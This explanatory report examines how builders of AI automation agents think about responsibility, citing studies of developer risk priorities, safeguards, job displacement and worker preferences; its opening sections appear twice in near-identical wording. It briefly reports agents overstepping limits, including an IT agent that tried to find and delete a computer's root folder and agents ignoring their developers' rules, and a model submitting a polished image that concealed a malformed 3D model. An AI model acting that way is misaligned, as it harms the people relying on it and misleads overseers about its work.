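# How the people who build automation agents reason about responsibility for their effects

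## Who builds automation agents, and how their reasoning is studied

An automation agent is software that does work a person would otherwise do, pursuing a goal over several steps by using tools and acting on other systems. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a lot of text that can follow instructions, write, and choose a next step. The people who build agents decide what the software may do without asking, which errors are acceptable, and when the product is ready. Those decisions affect office workers, customers, and others, most of whom the builders will never meet. A small but growing body of research studies how builders think about these effects and who they think is responsible for dealing with them.

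In a company's accounts office, a clerk opens each invoice, looks up the matching order, writes to the supplier if the amounts differ, and enters the payment. An agent with the goal of paying valid invoices on time does the same work. It reads the email, searches the purchasing system, drafts the question to the supplier and schedules the transfer. Older software for robotic process automation (RPA) could do part of this by operating other programs as a clerk would, but it follows fixed rules and tends to fail when an invoice arrives in a layout that nobody planned for. An agent chooses its own next step. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), an interview study at IBM, defines an agentic product as one with a large general-purpose model, access to tools, and the autonomy to decide which actions to take towards a set goal.

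Several groups of people contribute to the invoice agent. A model developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, trains the language model. Tool authors write the connectors that let the model read mail or post a payment. A product team combines the model and tools, writes the standing instructions, and decides which actions need a person's approval. An integrator (perhaps a consultancy, perhaps the customer's own IT staff) connects the product to one company's accounts and sets its permissions. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent, in this case the company whose invoices it handles. "Builder" covers anyone who makes such a system, whether engineer, researcher, designer, product manager or founder. One firm can have several of these roles, and a deployer that writes its own agent also employs builders.

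### How much work agents can do

How much builders' decisions matter depends on how much work agents can do, and that has changed within about a year. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gathered 240 finished projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis, most of them from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. The projects had taken the human professionals a median of 11.5 hours. The researchers gave agents the same briefs and files, and in October 2025 the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic presented on November 9, 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reached 41.3%, according to the benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. What builders owe to the people who used to do such work was a fairly hypothetical question in October 2025, but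 it no longer is.

The 41.3% is a share of these projects, not of jobs. Human judges compare the two deliverables and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as the commissioned work. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out physical work, work whose results take time to appear, and projects that require dealing with other people. Holding a job requires more than completing such projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

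A model's score reflects the work of the many parties who built the model and the tools it was tested with. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for an earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5. The testers ran it inside Anthropic's coding agent, added a tool for clicking and typing, supplied more than thirty professional applications, and set up a second agent to criticise the first one's drafts. In the same round of tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that came from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to be based on was malformed. A client who accepted the picture and tried to build from the 3D model would have a fair complaint, but it is not obvious who the complaint should be against.

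### Kinds of responsibility

People ordinarily use the word "responsible" for several different relations between a person and a harm. Suppose the invoice agent pays a forged invoice and the company cannot recover the money.

The engineer who wrote the mail connector is partly causally responsible, because without the connector the forgery would not have reached the payment system. Causal responsibility means only that someone's conduct helped to bring the outcome about. A tester who was supposed to try forged documents on the product but didn't would have failed in a role responsibility, a duty that comes with a job or position, even if no forgery had ever turned up. A product manager who released the agent knowing that it could not spot forgeries is a good candidate for moral responsibility, which means being a fit target of blame or praise. The finance director did none of these things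 but has to explain the loss to the board and may lose a bonus over it. This is accountability, which means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can question and sanction it.

Moral responsibility has the strictest requirements. Most philosophical accounts share three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). The person must have a causal connection to the outcome, usually with some control over it, must have been able to know and weigh the possible consequences, and must have been free to act differently. The connector's author helped cause the loss but may have been unable to foresee it, and we usually excuse people for what they could not have known.

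Someone can be accountable without being at fault. The political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relation in which an actor has an enforceable obligation to explain itself to a forum and may face sanctions. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, adopt his definition and point out that an organisation may name someone as the accountable party because of their rank, wealth or ability to give explanations, whether or not that person did the damage. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, holds that there is no accountability without sanctions. Kun's examples of forums include a manager who reviews developers' work, a regulator, and voters. So a builder can be accountable to a manager for shipping on time but to nobody for what happens to a clerk whose work is automated.

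The examples so far start from a harm that has already happened, but builders also have to reason about what they ought to do before anything goes wrong. Some have taken a very broad view of their responsibility. In 1947 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, wrote a letter saying he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". Ruster quotes the letter at length in *Responsible AI Practices*. Wiener was taking responsibility for what strangers might do with his ideas, which few job descriptions require.

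### The problem of many hands

Blame gets harder to place as the number of contributors grows. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum examined this difficulty, known as the problem of many hands, in "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996). Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restate the argument, which starts from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's analysis of blame. In that analysis, a person is to blame for a harm if their action caused it and the action was faulty. When someone works alone, the same action usually meets both conditions. In a company, dozens of people design, code, test, sell and configure a product, and the faulty action and the one that caused the harm can belong to different people. A careless act may have been harmless on its own, while the act that finally led to the harm may have been sensible.

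The standard case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causes included software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims about reliability, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, concluded that it was hard to blame any single person. One operator testified that the interface showed so many cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to patient safety, that she had become used to them. She tended to ignore them, and so failed to notice when the machine was set to overdose a patient.

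People can still be responsible in these cases. Many of those involved could have acted differently, but it is hard to work out who should answer for the harm. Nissenbaum feared that in a computerised society nobody would step forward after a harm, sometimes because they were honestly unsure who should and sometimes because they were deliberately avoiding responsibility. (She named three further barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software firms can own a product without being liable for it.) Outsiders can hardly tell the two apart, and distance makes both the uncertainty and the avoidance easier. Designers of an automated system choose in advance how it will make decisions and rarely see the people it affects, which can weaken their sense of having done anything to anyone.

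In a harder version of the problem, even a full investigation would find no one to blame. In the forged invoice case, the three conditions of moral responsibility could be split among the builders. The connector's author helped cause the loss but did not know about the weakness. A junior tester knew about it but had no power to hold the release. An executive had that power but never heard about the weakness. Together they met all three conditions, but each lacked at least one that blame requires.

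One reply is that people can have a duty to find out or to speak up, so the executive's ignorance and the tester's silence are themselves faults. I don't see how to settle by argument alone whether that reply is fair.

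## Who builds automation agents, and how their reasoning is studied

An automation agent is software that does work a person would otherwise do, pursuing a goal over several steps by using tools and acting on other systems. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that has been trained on vast amounts of text and can follow instructions, write, and choose a next step. The people who make agents decide what the software may do without asking, which errors to accept, and when the product is ready. Those decisions affect office workers, customers, and strangers. A small but growing body of research studies how the makers think about these effects and who they believe is responsible for dealing with them.

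When an invoice arrives in a company's accounts office, a clerk opens it, looks up the matching order, writes to the supplier if the amounts differ, and enters the payment. An agent with the goal of paying valid invoices on time does the same work by reading the email, searching the purchasing system, drafting the question to the supplier and scheduling the transfer. Robotic process automation (RPA), an older kind of office software, could do part of this. It operates other programs as a clerk would, but it follows fixed rules and tends to fail when an invoice arrives in a layout that nobody planned for. An agent chooses its own next step. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), an interview study at IBM, defines an agentic product as one with a large general-purpose model, access to tools, and the autonomy to decide which actions to take towards a set goal.

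Several groups of people build or run the invoice agent. A model developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, trains the language model. Tool authors write the connectors that let the model read mail or post a payment. A product team combines the model and tools, writes the standing instructions, and decides which actions need a person's approval. An integrator (perhaps a consultancy, perhaps the customer's own IT staff) connects the product to one company's accounts and sets its permissions. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to use, in this case the company that runs it on its invoices. "Builder" covers anyone who makes such a system, whether engineer, researcher, designer, product manager or founder. One firm can have several of these roles, and a deployer that writes its own agent employs builders too.

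### How much work agents can do

How much builders' decisions matter depends on how much work agents can do, and that has changed within about a year. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gathered 240 finished projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis, most of them from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. The projects had taken the human professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Agents were given the same briefs and files, and in October 2025 the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5.2, the subject of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), reached 41.3% in November 2026, according to the benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The question of what builders owe to the people who used to do such work was fairly hypothetical in October 2025, but no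 longer is.

The 41.3% is a share of these projects, not of jobs. Human judges compare the two deliverables and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as the commissioned work. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out physical work, work whose results take time to appear, and projects that require dealing with other people. A job requires more than completing such projects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

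A score also depends on more than the model. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for an earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5. The testers ran it inside Anthropic's coding agent, added a tool for clicking and typing, supplied more than thirty professional applications, and set a second agent to criticise the first one's drafts. The score therefore reflects the work of many parties. In the same round of tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that came from an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was malformed. A client who accepted the picture and tried to build from the 3D model would have a fair complaint, but it is not obvious which party the complaint should be against.

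### Kinds of responsibility

In ordinary speech, "responsible" can describe several different relations between a person and a harm. Suppose the invoice agent pays a forged invoice and the company cannot recover the money.

The engineer who wrote the mail connector is causally responsible, in part, because without the connector the forgery would not have reached the payment system. Causal responsibility means only that someone's conduct helped to bring about the outcome. Suppose a tester was assigned to try forged documents on the product and didn't do it. The tester failed in a role responsibility, a duty that comes with a job or position, and would have failed in it even if no forgery had ever turned up. A product manager who knew that the agent could not spot forgeries and released it anyway is a good candidate for moral responsibility, which means deserving blame or praise. The finance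 director had no part in any of this but is accountable, which means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can question and sanction it. The director has to explain the loss to the board and may lose a bonus over it.

Moral responsibility has the strictest requirements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions that most philosophical accounts share. The person must be causally connected to the outcome, usually with some control over it, must have been able to know and weigh the possible consequences, and must have been free to act differently. The connector's author helped to cause the loss but may have been unable to foresee it, which would normally count as an excuse.

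Someone can be accountable without being at fault. The political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has an enforceable obligation to explain itself and may face sanctions. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) adopt this definition in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* and point out that the accountable party may be someone who did not directly cause the harm but has the rank, the money or the ability to explain it. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, holds that there is no accountability without a sanction, and gives examples of forums that include a manager who reviews developers' work, a regulator, and voters. A builder can therefore be accountable to a manager for shipping on time without being accountable to anyone for what happens to the clerk.

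The examples so far concern harm that has already happened, but builders also have to reason about what they ought to do before anything goes wrong. Some have taken a very broad view of their responsibility. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* quotes a 1947 letter in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener, a leading figure in cybernetics, wrote that he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". Wiener was taking responsibility for what strangers might do with his ideas, which few jobs require.

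### The problem of many hands

Blame gets harder to place as the number of contributors grows. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum examined this difficulty, the problem of many hands, in her 1996 paper "Accountability in a Computerized Society". Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restate the argument, which starts from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's analysis that a person is to blame for a harm if their action caused it and was faulty. When someone works alone, the same action usually meets both conditions. In a company, dozens of people design, code, test, sell and configure a product, so a careless act may be one that would have done no harm on its own, and the act that finally caused the harm may have been sensible.

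The standard case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causes included software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims about reliability, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, concluded that it was hard to blame any single person. One operator testified that she had become used to the machine's many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. An interface that other people had designed led her into the habit of ignoring them, so she missed the moment when the machine was about to overdose a patient.

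Someone may still have been responsible, since many of the people involved could have acted differently, but it is hard to work out who should answer for the harm. Nissenbaum feared that in a computerised society nobody would take responsibility after a harm, out of either honest puzzlement or deliberate avoidance. She named three further barriers to accountability: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting software firms own a product without being liable for it. Puzzlement and avoidance look much the same from the outside, and distance makes both easier. The designers of an automated system decide in advance how it will make decisions and rarely see the people it affects, which can weaken their sense of having done anything to anyone.

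In a harder version of the problem, even a full investigation would find no one to blame. This could happen with the forged invoice if the three conditions of moral responsibility were split among a different set of builders. The developer who wrote the connector helped to cause the loss but didn't know about the weakness. A junior tester knew about it but had no power to hold the release. An executive had that power but never heard about the weakness. None of them met all three conditions, although together they did.

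One reply is that people can have a duty to find out or to speak up, so the executive's ignorance and the tester's silence are themselves faults. Whether that reply is fair depends on facts such as what the tester saw, whom the tester could have told, and what happened to the last person who tried. Researchers have three main ways of investigating these facts.

### Surveys, interviews and ethnographies

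A survey puts the same questions to many people, so it can show how common a view is and whether groups differ. Jakesch and colleagues, whose 2022 study Kun cites, used one to show that AI practitioners can have different priorities from the general population. Surveys are much less useful for learning people's reasons. A respondent may tick "fairness is very important" because of a law, a personal conviction, or a sense that it is the right answer to give.

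Interviewers can ask developers to explain their reasoning. Lee and colleagues asked developers to recall a recent discussion of a risk in their own product, then to rank five risks and explain the order, which keeps the conversation close to real cases. But the counts in interview studies are easy to misread. If eight of 35 people bring up a risk, that shows only that eight thought of it during an hour's conversation. The other 27 might well have agreed with them if the interviewer had raised it.

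Ethnographers watch people work, often for months or years. This suits questions about responsibility, because people settle much of it in passing. Neyland, in a 2016 paper that Kun quotes, described the development of a video surveillance system that was meant to be accountable. He found accountability "distributed among project members and the ethics board", with questions returning to the team between meetings and continuing into later projects. An interview with one member would have revealed only part of this. However, an ethnographer usually sees only one team or a few, and only where someone has agreed to let an observer in.

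That agreement is a weak point for all three methods, because employers control access to their staff and can set terms. An internal committee reviewed the IBM study and did not let the researchers record age or gender, so the results cannot show whether, say, younger developers saw the risks differently. The three people who coded the transcripts were IBM employees at the time. The paper discloses this, and co-authors from outside the company helped develop the themes as a check. The results do not flatter the industry, so company approval evidently did not prevent criticism. But studies that employers turn down do not appear in the literature, and nobody knows how many there have been.

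Samples from a single company may not represent builders elsewhere. IBM had an AI ethics board and software for governing its AI systems, and a ten-person start-up may have neither. Everyone in the IBM sample had also done some work on the risks of their agents. The sample therefore leaves out developers who never considered risk, which probably makes builders as a whole look more attentive to it than they are.

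People also tend to give answers that reflect well on themselves. A developer who talks to a researcher about harm may want to sound both conscientious and loyal, particularly when the interviewer works for the same company, as at IBM. Removing names from the recordings reduces fear of the boss more than it reduces the wish to look good. It is reasonable to give more weight to an admission that makes the speaker look bad than to an expression of concern.

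Even sincere answers can be poor guides to what people do, and the best evidence of this comes from studies of whole companies. Ruster describes a 1999 study by Weaver, Treviño and Cochran of the large American firms in the Fortune 1000. Most had adopted ethics policies and codes, which are easy to adopt, but the firms varied greatly in how far they put them into practice. A 2024 study by Bughin of large global firms found much the same for responsible AI, with plenty of principles but extensive use of them in only a few places. The gap is harder to measure for individuals, because researchers often have only the builder's own account of both what they believe and what they do. A builder who says "I would refuse to work on that" is predicting their own behavior, so a delayed release, a signed letter or a resignation is better evidence, where one exists.

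Most studies of people who build agents date from 2025 and 2026, and Lee and colleagues wrote in 2026 that little was known about how developers of agentic products perceive and prioritise the risks. Much of the evidence therefore comes from older research on machine-learning engineers and software engineers. A good deal of it should apply to agent builders, because the barriers to responsible practice that Ruster draws from the literature depend little on what the software does. These barriers are a belief that technology is neutral, a lack of power to act, organisational culture, and modularity, which means building a system from separate parts that can be used without knowing how they work inside. The older research is a less certain guide to how people think about software that acts on its own. An engineer whose model scored loan applications could say, often truthfully, that a loan officer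 made the decision, but the builder of an agent that pays invoices unattended has no such person to point to.

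## Which effects builders notice and which they put first

In interviews from 2019, before agents of the current kind existed, developers thought of harm mainly as physical harm. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with six people at five companies that made AI systems, including a large vehicle company and a small healthcare firm. All six said that ethics was useful to their organisation but that their development practices did not take it into account. The developer at the healthcare firm felt directly responsible for the wellbeing of some users, but some of the others believed that their systems could do no direct harm even if they went wrong, for instance because the product was purely digital business software.

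*Implementing Ethics in AI* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019) reports much the same from eight interviews on three Finnish healthcare projects. One team was making a statistical tool for detecting social marginalisation. Its data analyst saw that the tool might affect how a region distributed its funds, or lead a school to take useless action, but discounted these effects, saying that "no one is going to die because of it". Other developers could also imagine social effects of their systems, but they had no method for dealing with them and no project required it, so they did not act on their concerns. Fourteen interviews are too few to show how common this attitude was.

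By 2026 developers could list many more risks, but most were ways the product could fail. The fullest evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams. These developers built agents for many kinds of work, most often in customer support, information technology and corporate services.

### How the researchers questioned developers

Lee and colleagues borrowed a framework from security research, where it explains why some computer users adopt safe habits and others don't. In this framework, people need to be aware of a harm, motivated to address it, and able to do so. A builder of the invoice agent might never have thought of forged invoices, might have thought of them but had a release date to meet, or might have wanted a safeguard that nobody had invented yet.

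Before the interview, each developer filled in a questionnaire. They chose the three principles most concerning for their own product from a list of eight, which included fairness, accountability, and privacy and security. They then rated how relevant various agent risks were to that product, but saw only the risks that the researchers had filed under those three principles. The researchers randomly selected five of the risks the developer had rated as relevant. During the interview, the developer ranked these five by importance and explained the ranking.

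For the last exercise, developers picked a risk that their team had already tried to reduce and drew a "bow-tie" diagram of it, with the risk in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. They then added controls on both sides. If the risk is that the invoice agent pays a forged invoice, one cause might be that it accepts any email with a supplier's name on it. Checking the bank details against the supplier's file would be a preventive control, on the left. Delaying payment by a day would be a protective control, on the right, because it gives someone time to cancel.

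### The risks developers raised

Ten agent risks came up when developers discussed what concerned them most.

| Risk | Developers who raised it (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate results from the model | 19 |
| Actions that nobody can explain or trace | 16 |
| Leaks of confidential or personal data | 14 |
| Attacks on, or damage to, connected tools and data | 10 |
| Agent breaks the rules its developers gave it | 8 |
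| Behaviour that nobody can reproduce | 8 |
| Unclear accountability for the agent's actions | 8 |
| Errors that build up across components | 7 |
| Delays that build up across components | 4 |
| Outsiders gaining control of the agent | 3 |

Several of these are old problems that autonomy makes worse. Language models have always made mistakes, but an agent carries an early mistake into its later steps. Connected tools increase the harm a mistake can do. A cybersecurity team flagged one developer's IT agent for trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a computer. Rules are a weak defence, and one developer said that the agent's constraints were "not really constraints". Developers often write rules as plain-language instructions, which the model may not follow.

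Developers had little help in working out what could go wrong. Nine said agents were too new for there to be established practices or experienced colleagues, and one spoke of "zero resources available". Eight said hype made it hard to tell what agents could realistically do, and therefore which risks deserved attention. So developers relied on their own judgement and their memory of building earlier kinds of AI, which probably led them to focus on technical faults they had seen before.

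### What moved a risk up or down the list

When developers explained their rankings, 14 of the 35 mentioned the quality of the agent's work. Thirteen mentioned whether users would adopt the product, 12 the severity of failures once the product was in use, 11 regulation, and nine the business's objectives or its clients' concerns. A developer whose agent answered questions about credit cards ranked invented answers as serious because they could cost customers a lot of money and because regulations applied. Another ranked leaks of personal data to outside tools first because clients always worried about such leaks.

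In both cases the developer was attending to a real harm to other people, but it seems to matter a great deal that the client or the regulator had made that harm a problem for the product. Regulation also forced the healthcare firm in the 2019 interviews to deal with some ethical issues, whether or not its developers would have raised them. Developers have no such outside pressure to prioritize a harm to people who are neither clients nor users and whom no regulation protects.

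Developers' rankings reflected more than how bad they thought each risk was. Fourteen considered how much they trusted the system they had already built. Developers also tended to rank a risk lower if they knew an easy fix, so a low rank doesn't necessarily mean they thought the risk was minor. They tended to rank a risk higher if nobody understood how to fix it. One prioritized leaks of proprietary data partly because the agent could leak information in so many unpredictable ways.

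Developers described the drawbacks of safeguards in detail. The most common was engineering work, which 22 mentioned. A safeguard makes an already complicated system more complex, and someone has to maintain it as attacks and models change. Twelve said that safeguards could make the agent perform worse, ten that they competed with business priorities, and nine that there wasn't enough time. Six mentioned the expense of extra computation. Fifteen also described limited ownership of risks, for instance when another team had built the component. The team faces the drawbacks of a safeguard now, but the harm it would prevent may never happen, or may happen to someone the team will never hear from. Even a conscientious developer could therefore find a safeguard hard to justify at a planning meeting.

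### Why safeguards made the agents less agentic

Long tasks worry developers because an agent with a respectable success rate on each step can still be a poor product. Suppose a job takes ten steps, each step works 95% of the time, and one failed step ruins the result. If the failures are independent, the chance of success is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. With twenty steps it falls to about 36%. To finish the ten-step job 95% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. This is a simplification, since real failures are not independent and agents sometimes notice and repair their own mistakes.

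A product team usually can't make the underlying model much more reliable, so it shortens the run or adds checks. If a person reviews and corrects the invoice agent's work after step five, only five unchecked steps remain, and the chance of a good result rises to about 77%. But this check requires a person to be there, which takes away some of the autonomy that made the agent attractive.

Most of the direct limits that the IBM developers put on their agents are of this kind. Fifteen made behaviour more predictable with fixed actions, responses or formats. Eight restricted the agent's tools or surroundings, seven required a person to approve or revise its actions, and five gave it easier goals or checked it partway through a long task. One developer had replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own queries, because the agent could handle more kinds of request. Its behaviour was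 less repeatable, however, and the developer described the later version as a "predefined workflow", which is much closer to robotic process automation.

Other safeguards don't restrict what the agent can do. Fourteen developers checked its work automatically, sometimes with a second model. In the calculation above, a checker that caught and fixed four out of five errors would bring each step to 99% and the whole job to about 90%. But such a checker may also be a language model, with blind spots of its own. Seventeen developers worried that their controls were inconsistent, and one called a checker of this kind "another point of failure". Thirteen said that agents were too new for mature controls to exist. Another developer described the disclaimer they had resorted to as "a crappy solution".

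Builders outside IBM made the same trade-off. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 agent builders, concentrating on 86 systems in use or on trial, and interviewed 20 teams. Reliability was the biggest development problem, and 68% of the systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The interviewed teams often released agents inside their own organisation first, where mistakes had smaller consequences and more people could catch them. Two of the researchers worked at IBM, but the teams came from many organisations.

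Those data are from April to November 2025. Models have improved a lot since, but that doesn't necessarily make agents safer. An agent that gets each step right 99.5% of the time has a 60% chance of success over a hundred steps, the same chance the less reliable agent had over ten. A builder can use a better model to reduce failures or to leave the agent alone for longer, and the second option saves more labour.

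### Why job loss and privacy rarely came up

Lee and colleagues compared their results with a survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries. Job availability and privacy were among the public's main concerns about AI in that survey, but the developers treated neither as central.

Eighteen of the 35 builders chose privacy and security as one of their three principles. Sixteen included a leak of confidential or personal information among the five risks they ranked, and 13 of those put it first. The builders clearly cared about data escaping from the system, but they seldom discussed the exposure that comes with an agent working as intended. An agent that acts for someone may need to read that person's messages, logs and personal files.

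The design of the questionnaire partly explains the silence about job loss. The researchers had filed job loss under "human, social and environmental wellbeing", and only three developers chose that principle, so the other 32 could not rank it. After the random draw, only one of the three had job loss among the five risks to rank. That developer, who worked on a customer-support agent, ranked it fourth, ahead of environmental impact. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the rankings about how developers would weigh job loss against, say, inaccuracy.

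The choice of principles is better evidence. All 35 developers saw the wellbeing principle on the list, but only three chose it. Two chose fairness, and 24 chose performance and testing. However, they were choosing what was most concerning for their product, and they may not see a clerk's job loss as a problem with the product if the agent works as intended.

Lee and colleagues caution that none of this shows that developers were unaware of the harms. They suggest that the usual procedures for identifying risks focus on whether a product is useful, gets adopted and works in practice, so nobody has an obvious occasion to bring up jobs. Other surveys support the caution, since people who make AI evidently can see harm in it when asked. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 76 AI practitioners from universities and industry. Of these, 46% saw AI's current effect on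 society as negative, and 51% said the same of its future effect. Among 212 members of the public, the figures were 83% and 77%. The respondents were volunteers, mostly in Europe, and were asked about AI in general, so their views of their own products may differ.

Pan and colleagues provide more direct evidence that builders notice the effect on human work. When they asked people with deployed agents why they had built them, 72% said one reason was to reduce the hours people spend on tasks. These builders had plainly thought about the hours and counted saving them as a benefit, though whether saved hours turn into lost jobs depends on the employer.

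If the main obstacle is that developers have no occasion to think about jobs, then adding a question about jobs to risk reviews should help. Lee and colleagues propose a similar approach, using software that prompts developers with possible downstream harms. I doubt this would be enough, given what the developers said about costs. A team that has written "job loss" on a form still has a deadline, and may have no client or regulator who asks what it did about that risk.

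The starting point of a risk review does affect what people find, though. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) started with jobs instead of products. They took 2,078 tasks from a US government database of occupations and had a language model write 8,356 scenarios of agents causing trouble. Mistaken actions by the agent made up 30.6%, which fits the IBM developers' concerns. The next largest category, at 21.3%, was the erosion of workers' skills and their ability to oversee the agent, which is not among the ten risks in the IBM interviews. Nearly all the scenarios in this second category involved agents that assisted a worker who stayed on the job. This matters for the safeguards described above because human review does little good if the reviewer has stopped checking.

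Job displacement accounted for only 1% of the scenarios, although the model rated 93% of those as high or critical in severity. Examining work task by task may hide displacement, since a job usually disappears only after an employer has automated many of its tasks. The percentages also come from one model's responses to one set of instructions. Workers who rated a sample of scenarios for their own occupations gave them an average plausibility of about four out of five, but those ratings don't measure how often such effects occur.

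The IBM study has further limits besides its single-company sample. The researchers did not tell participants what to count as a risk, so a developer who said nothing about jobs may have thought the interview was about something else. The coders also worked at IBM, so IBM employees decided whether a passing remark counted as a concern. Still, the attention to the product does not look like an accident of one study, because developers in the 2019 interviews also treated responsibility mainly as a matter of finances, customers and law. How strong the tendency is among builders generally remains uncertain.

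### What workers want from the same software

Workers notice different effects from builders because their own work changes. Shao and colleagues, in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), asked US workers about automating the tasks in their own jobs. Workers favoured automation for 46.1% of the tasks, even after considering job loss and how much they enjoyed the work. The researchers then matched companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator to the tasks their products addressed. In 41.0% of the matches, workers had little desire to have the task automated.

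Workers were favourable about fewer than half of all tasks, so companies that ignored workers' wishes when choosing tasks might have shown a similar mismatch. The figure is better evidence that start-ups pay little attention to those wishes than that they go against them.

In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked at how the software should behave. They surveyed 202 US workers and 197 developers about 171 work tasks through the online research platform Prolific. Workers said which traits they would want in an AI system that helped with a task they knew well, and developers said which traits they would give it. Each of the twelve questions used a five-point scale between two alternatives, such as a straightforward system and a polite one.

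The paper's main conclusion is that workers want AI to be straightforward, tolerant, practical and flexible, whereas developers aim to make it polite, strict, imaginative and determined. The researchers took these headline differences from answers by the language model GPT-4o, which they had simulate a worker and a developer for 10,131 tasks. In the human ratings alone, the largest gap was over whether a system should be explainable or fast (1.37 points), followed by whether it should be straightforward or polite (1.21). The gap over whether it should be practical or imaginative, one of the headline differences, was among the four smallest (0.87).

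Even these gaps partly reflect noise. The researchers averaged the size of each difference and ignored its direction, so random disagreement pushes the result above zero, and individual developers differed from one another by about 1.3 points on average. The contrast between straightforward and polite is the most believable, because it was large in both the human and the simulated answers. A production engineer who asks about a fault probably wants a short checklist, and would have to search for it in several courteous paragraphs. The developers in this sample may also differ from the people who build agents, because they needed a technical job and regular use of AI to qualify, but not experience building an agent.

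A gap like this can persist in a product that sells well. The IBM developers cared about adoption, but an employer often buys workplace software for other people to use, and may be satisfied with it when the users are not.

Ranjit and colleagues also asked workers what their tasks meant to them. Workers tended to associate the tasks that AI was more likely to affect with happiness and with freedom in how to do the work. Simulated ratings also linked these tasks to creativity, but the human ratings did not confirm that link. The researchers consider "mass demoralization" a more central risk than mass unemployment, since people may keep their jobs but lose the parts they liked. They asked only workers about meaning, so it is unknown whether developers would have recognised which tasks workers valued.

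## How builders justify automating other people's work

Builders who count saved hours as a benefit can usually explain why they think this is acceptable for the people who were paid for those hours. Five justifications are common: the work is unpleasant, the agent will help people and free them for better work, somebody else would build it anyway, the gains are large enough to compensate the people who lose out, and builders are automating their own jobs too. Some of these appear mostly in papers and marketing, and others mostly in private conversation. A builder may have taken the job for different reasons, but that wouldn't make the arguments wrong.

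*The Future Is Rosie?* (Riek and Irani, 2025), by a roboticist and a social scientist, is one of the broadest attacks on such arguments. It rejects five claims they often hear from technologists: that nobody wants the jobs, that labour shortages make automation necessary, that AI will augment workers instead of replacing them, that it will create new and better jobs, and that everyone will have more leisure. Riek and Irani describe the paper as, in a sense, a "motivated literature review", and they borrowed its form from labour organisers, who rehearse answers to the arguments workers are likely to hear. It is therefore a good guide to the case against automation, but it has much less about the main economic case in favour, which is that automation lets the same number of people produce more, so goods and services get cheaper for everyone, including workers.

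### The work is unpleasant

Robotics researchers often describe the work that machines should take over as "dull, dirty, dangerous". They argue that such work bores or harms the people who do it, who would be better off if a machine did it. This is obviously right for some jobs. Riek and Irani accept that robots should clear minefields and clean up hazardous waste. It is unclear how much further the argument extends, and robotics researchers have done little to find out.

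*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues, 2026) covers 919 peer-reviewed papers from 1980 to 2024 that used that phrase. Only 25 (2.7%) defined any of the three words, and only 80 (8.7%) named a job, most often pilot, soldier or farmer. Another count found that 194 (21%) cited a source for the idea, but only 15 of those citations led to a definition. All four researchers worked at a robotics institute, so this is criticism from inside the field.

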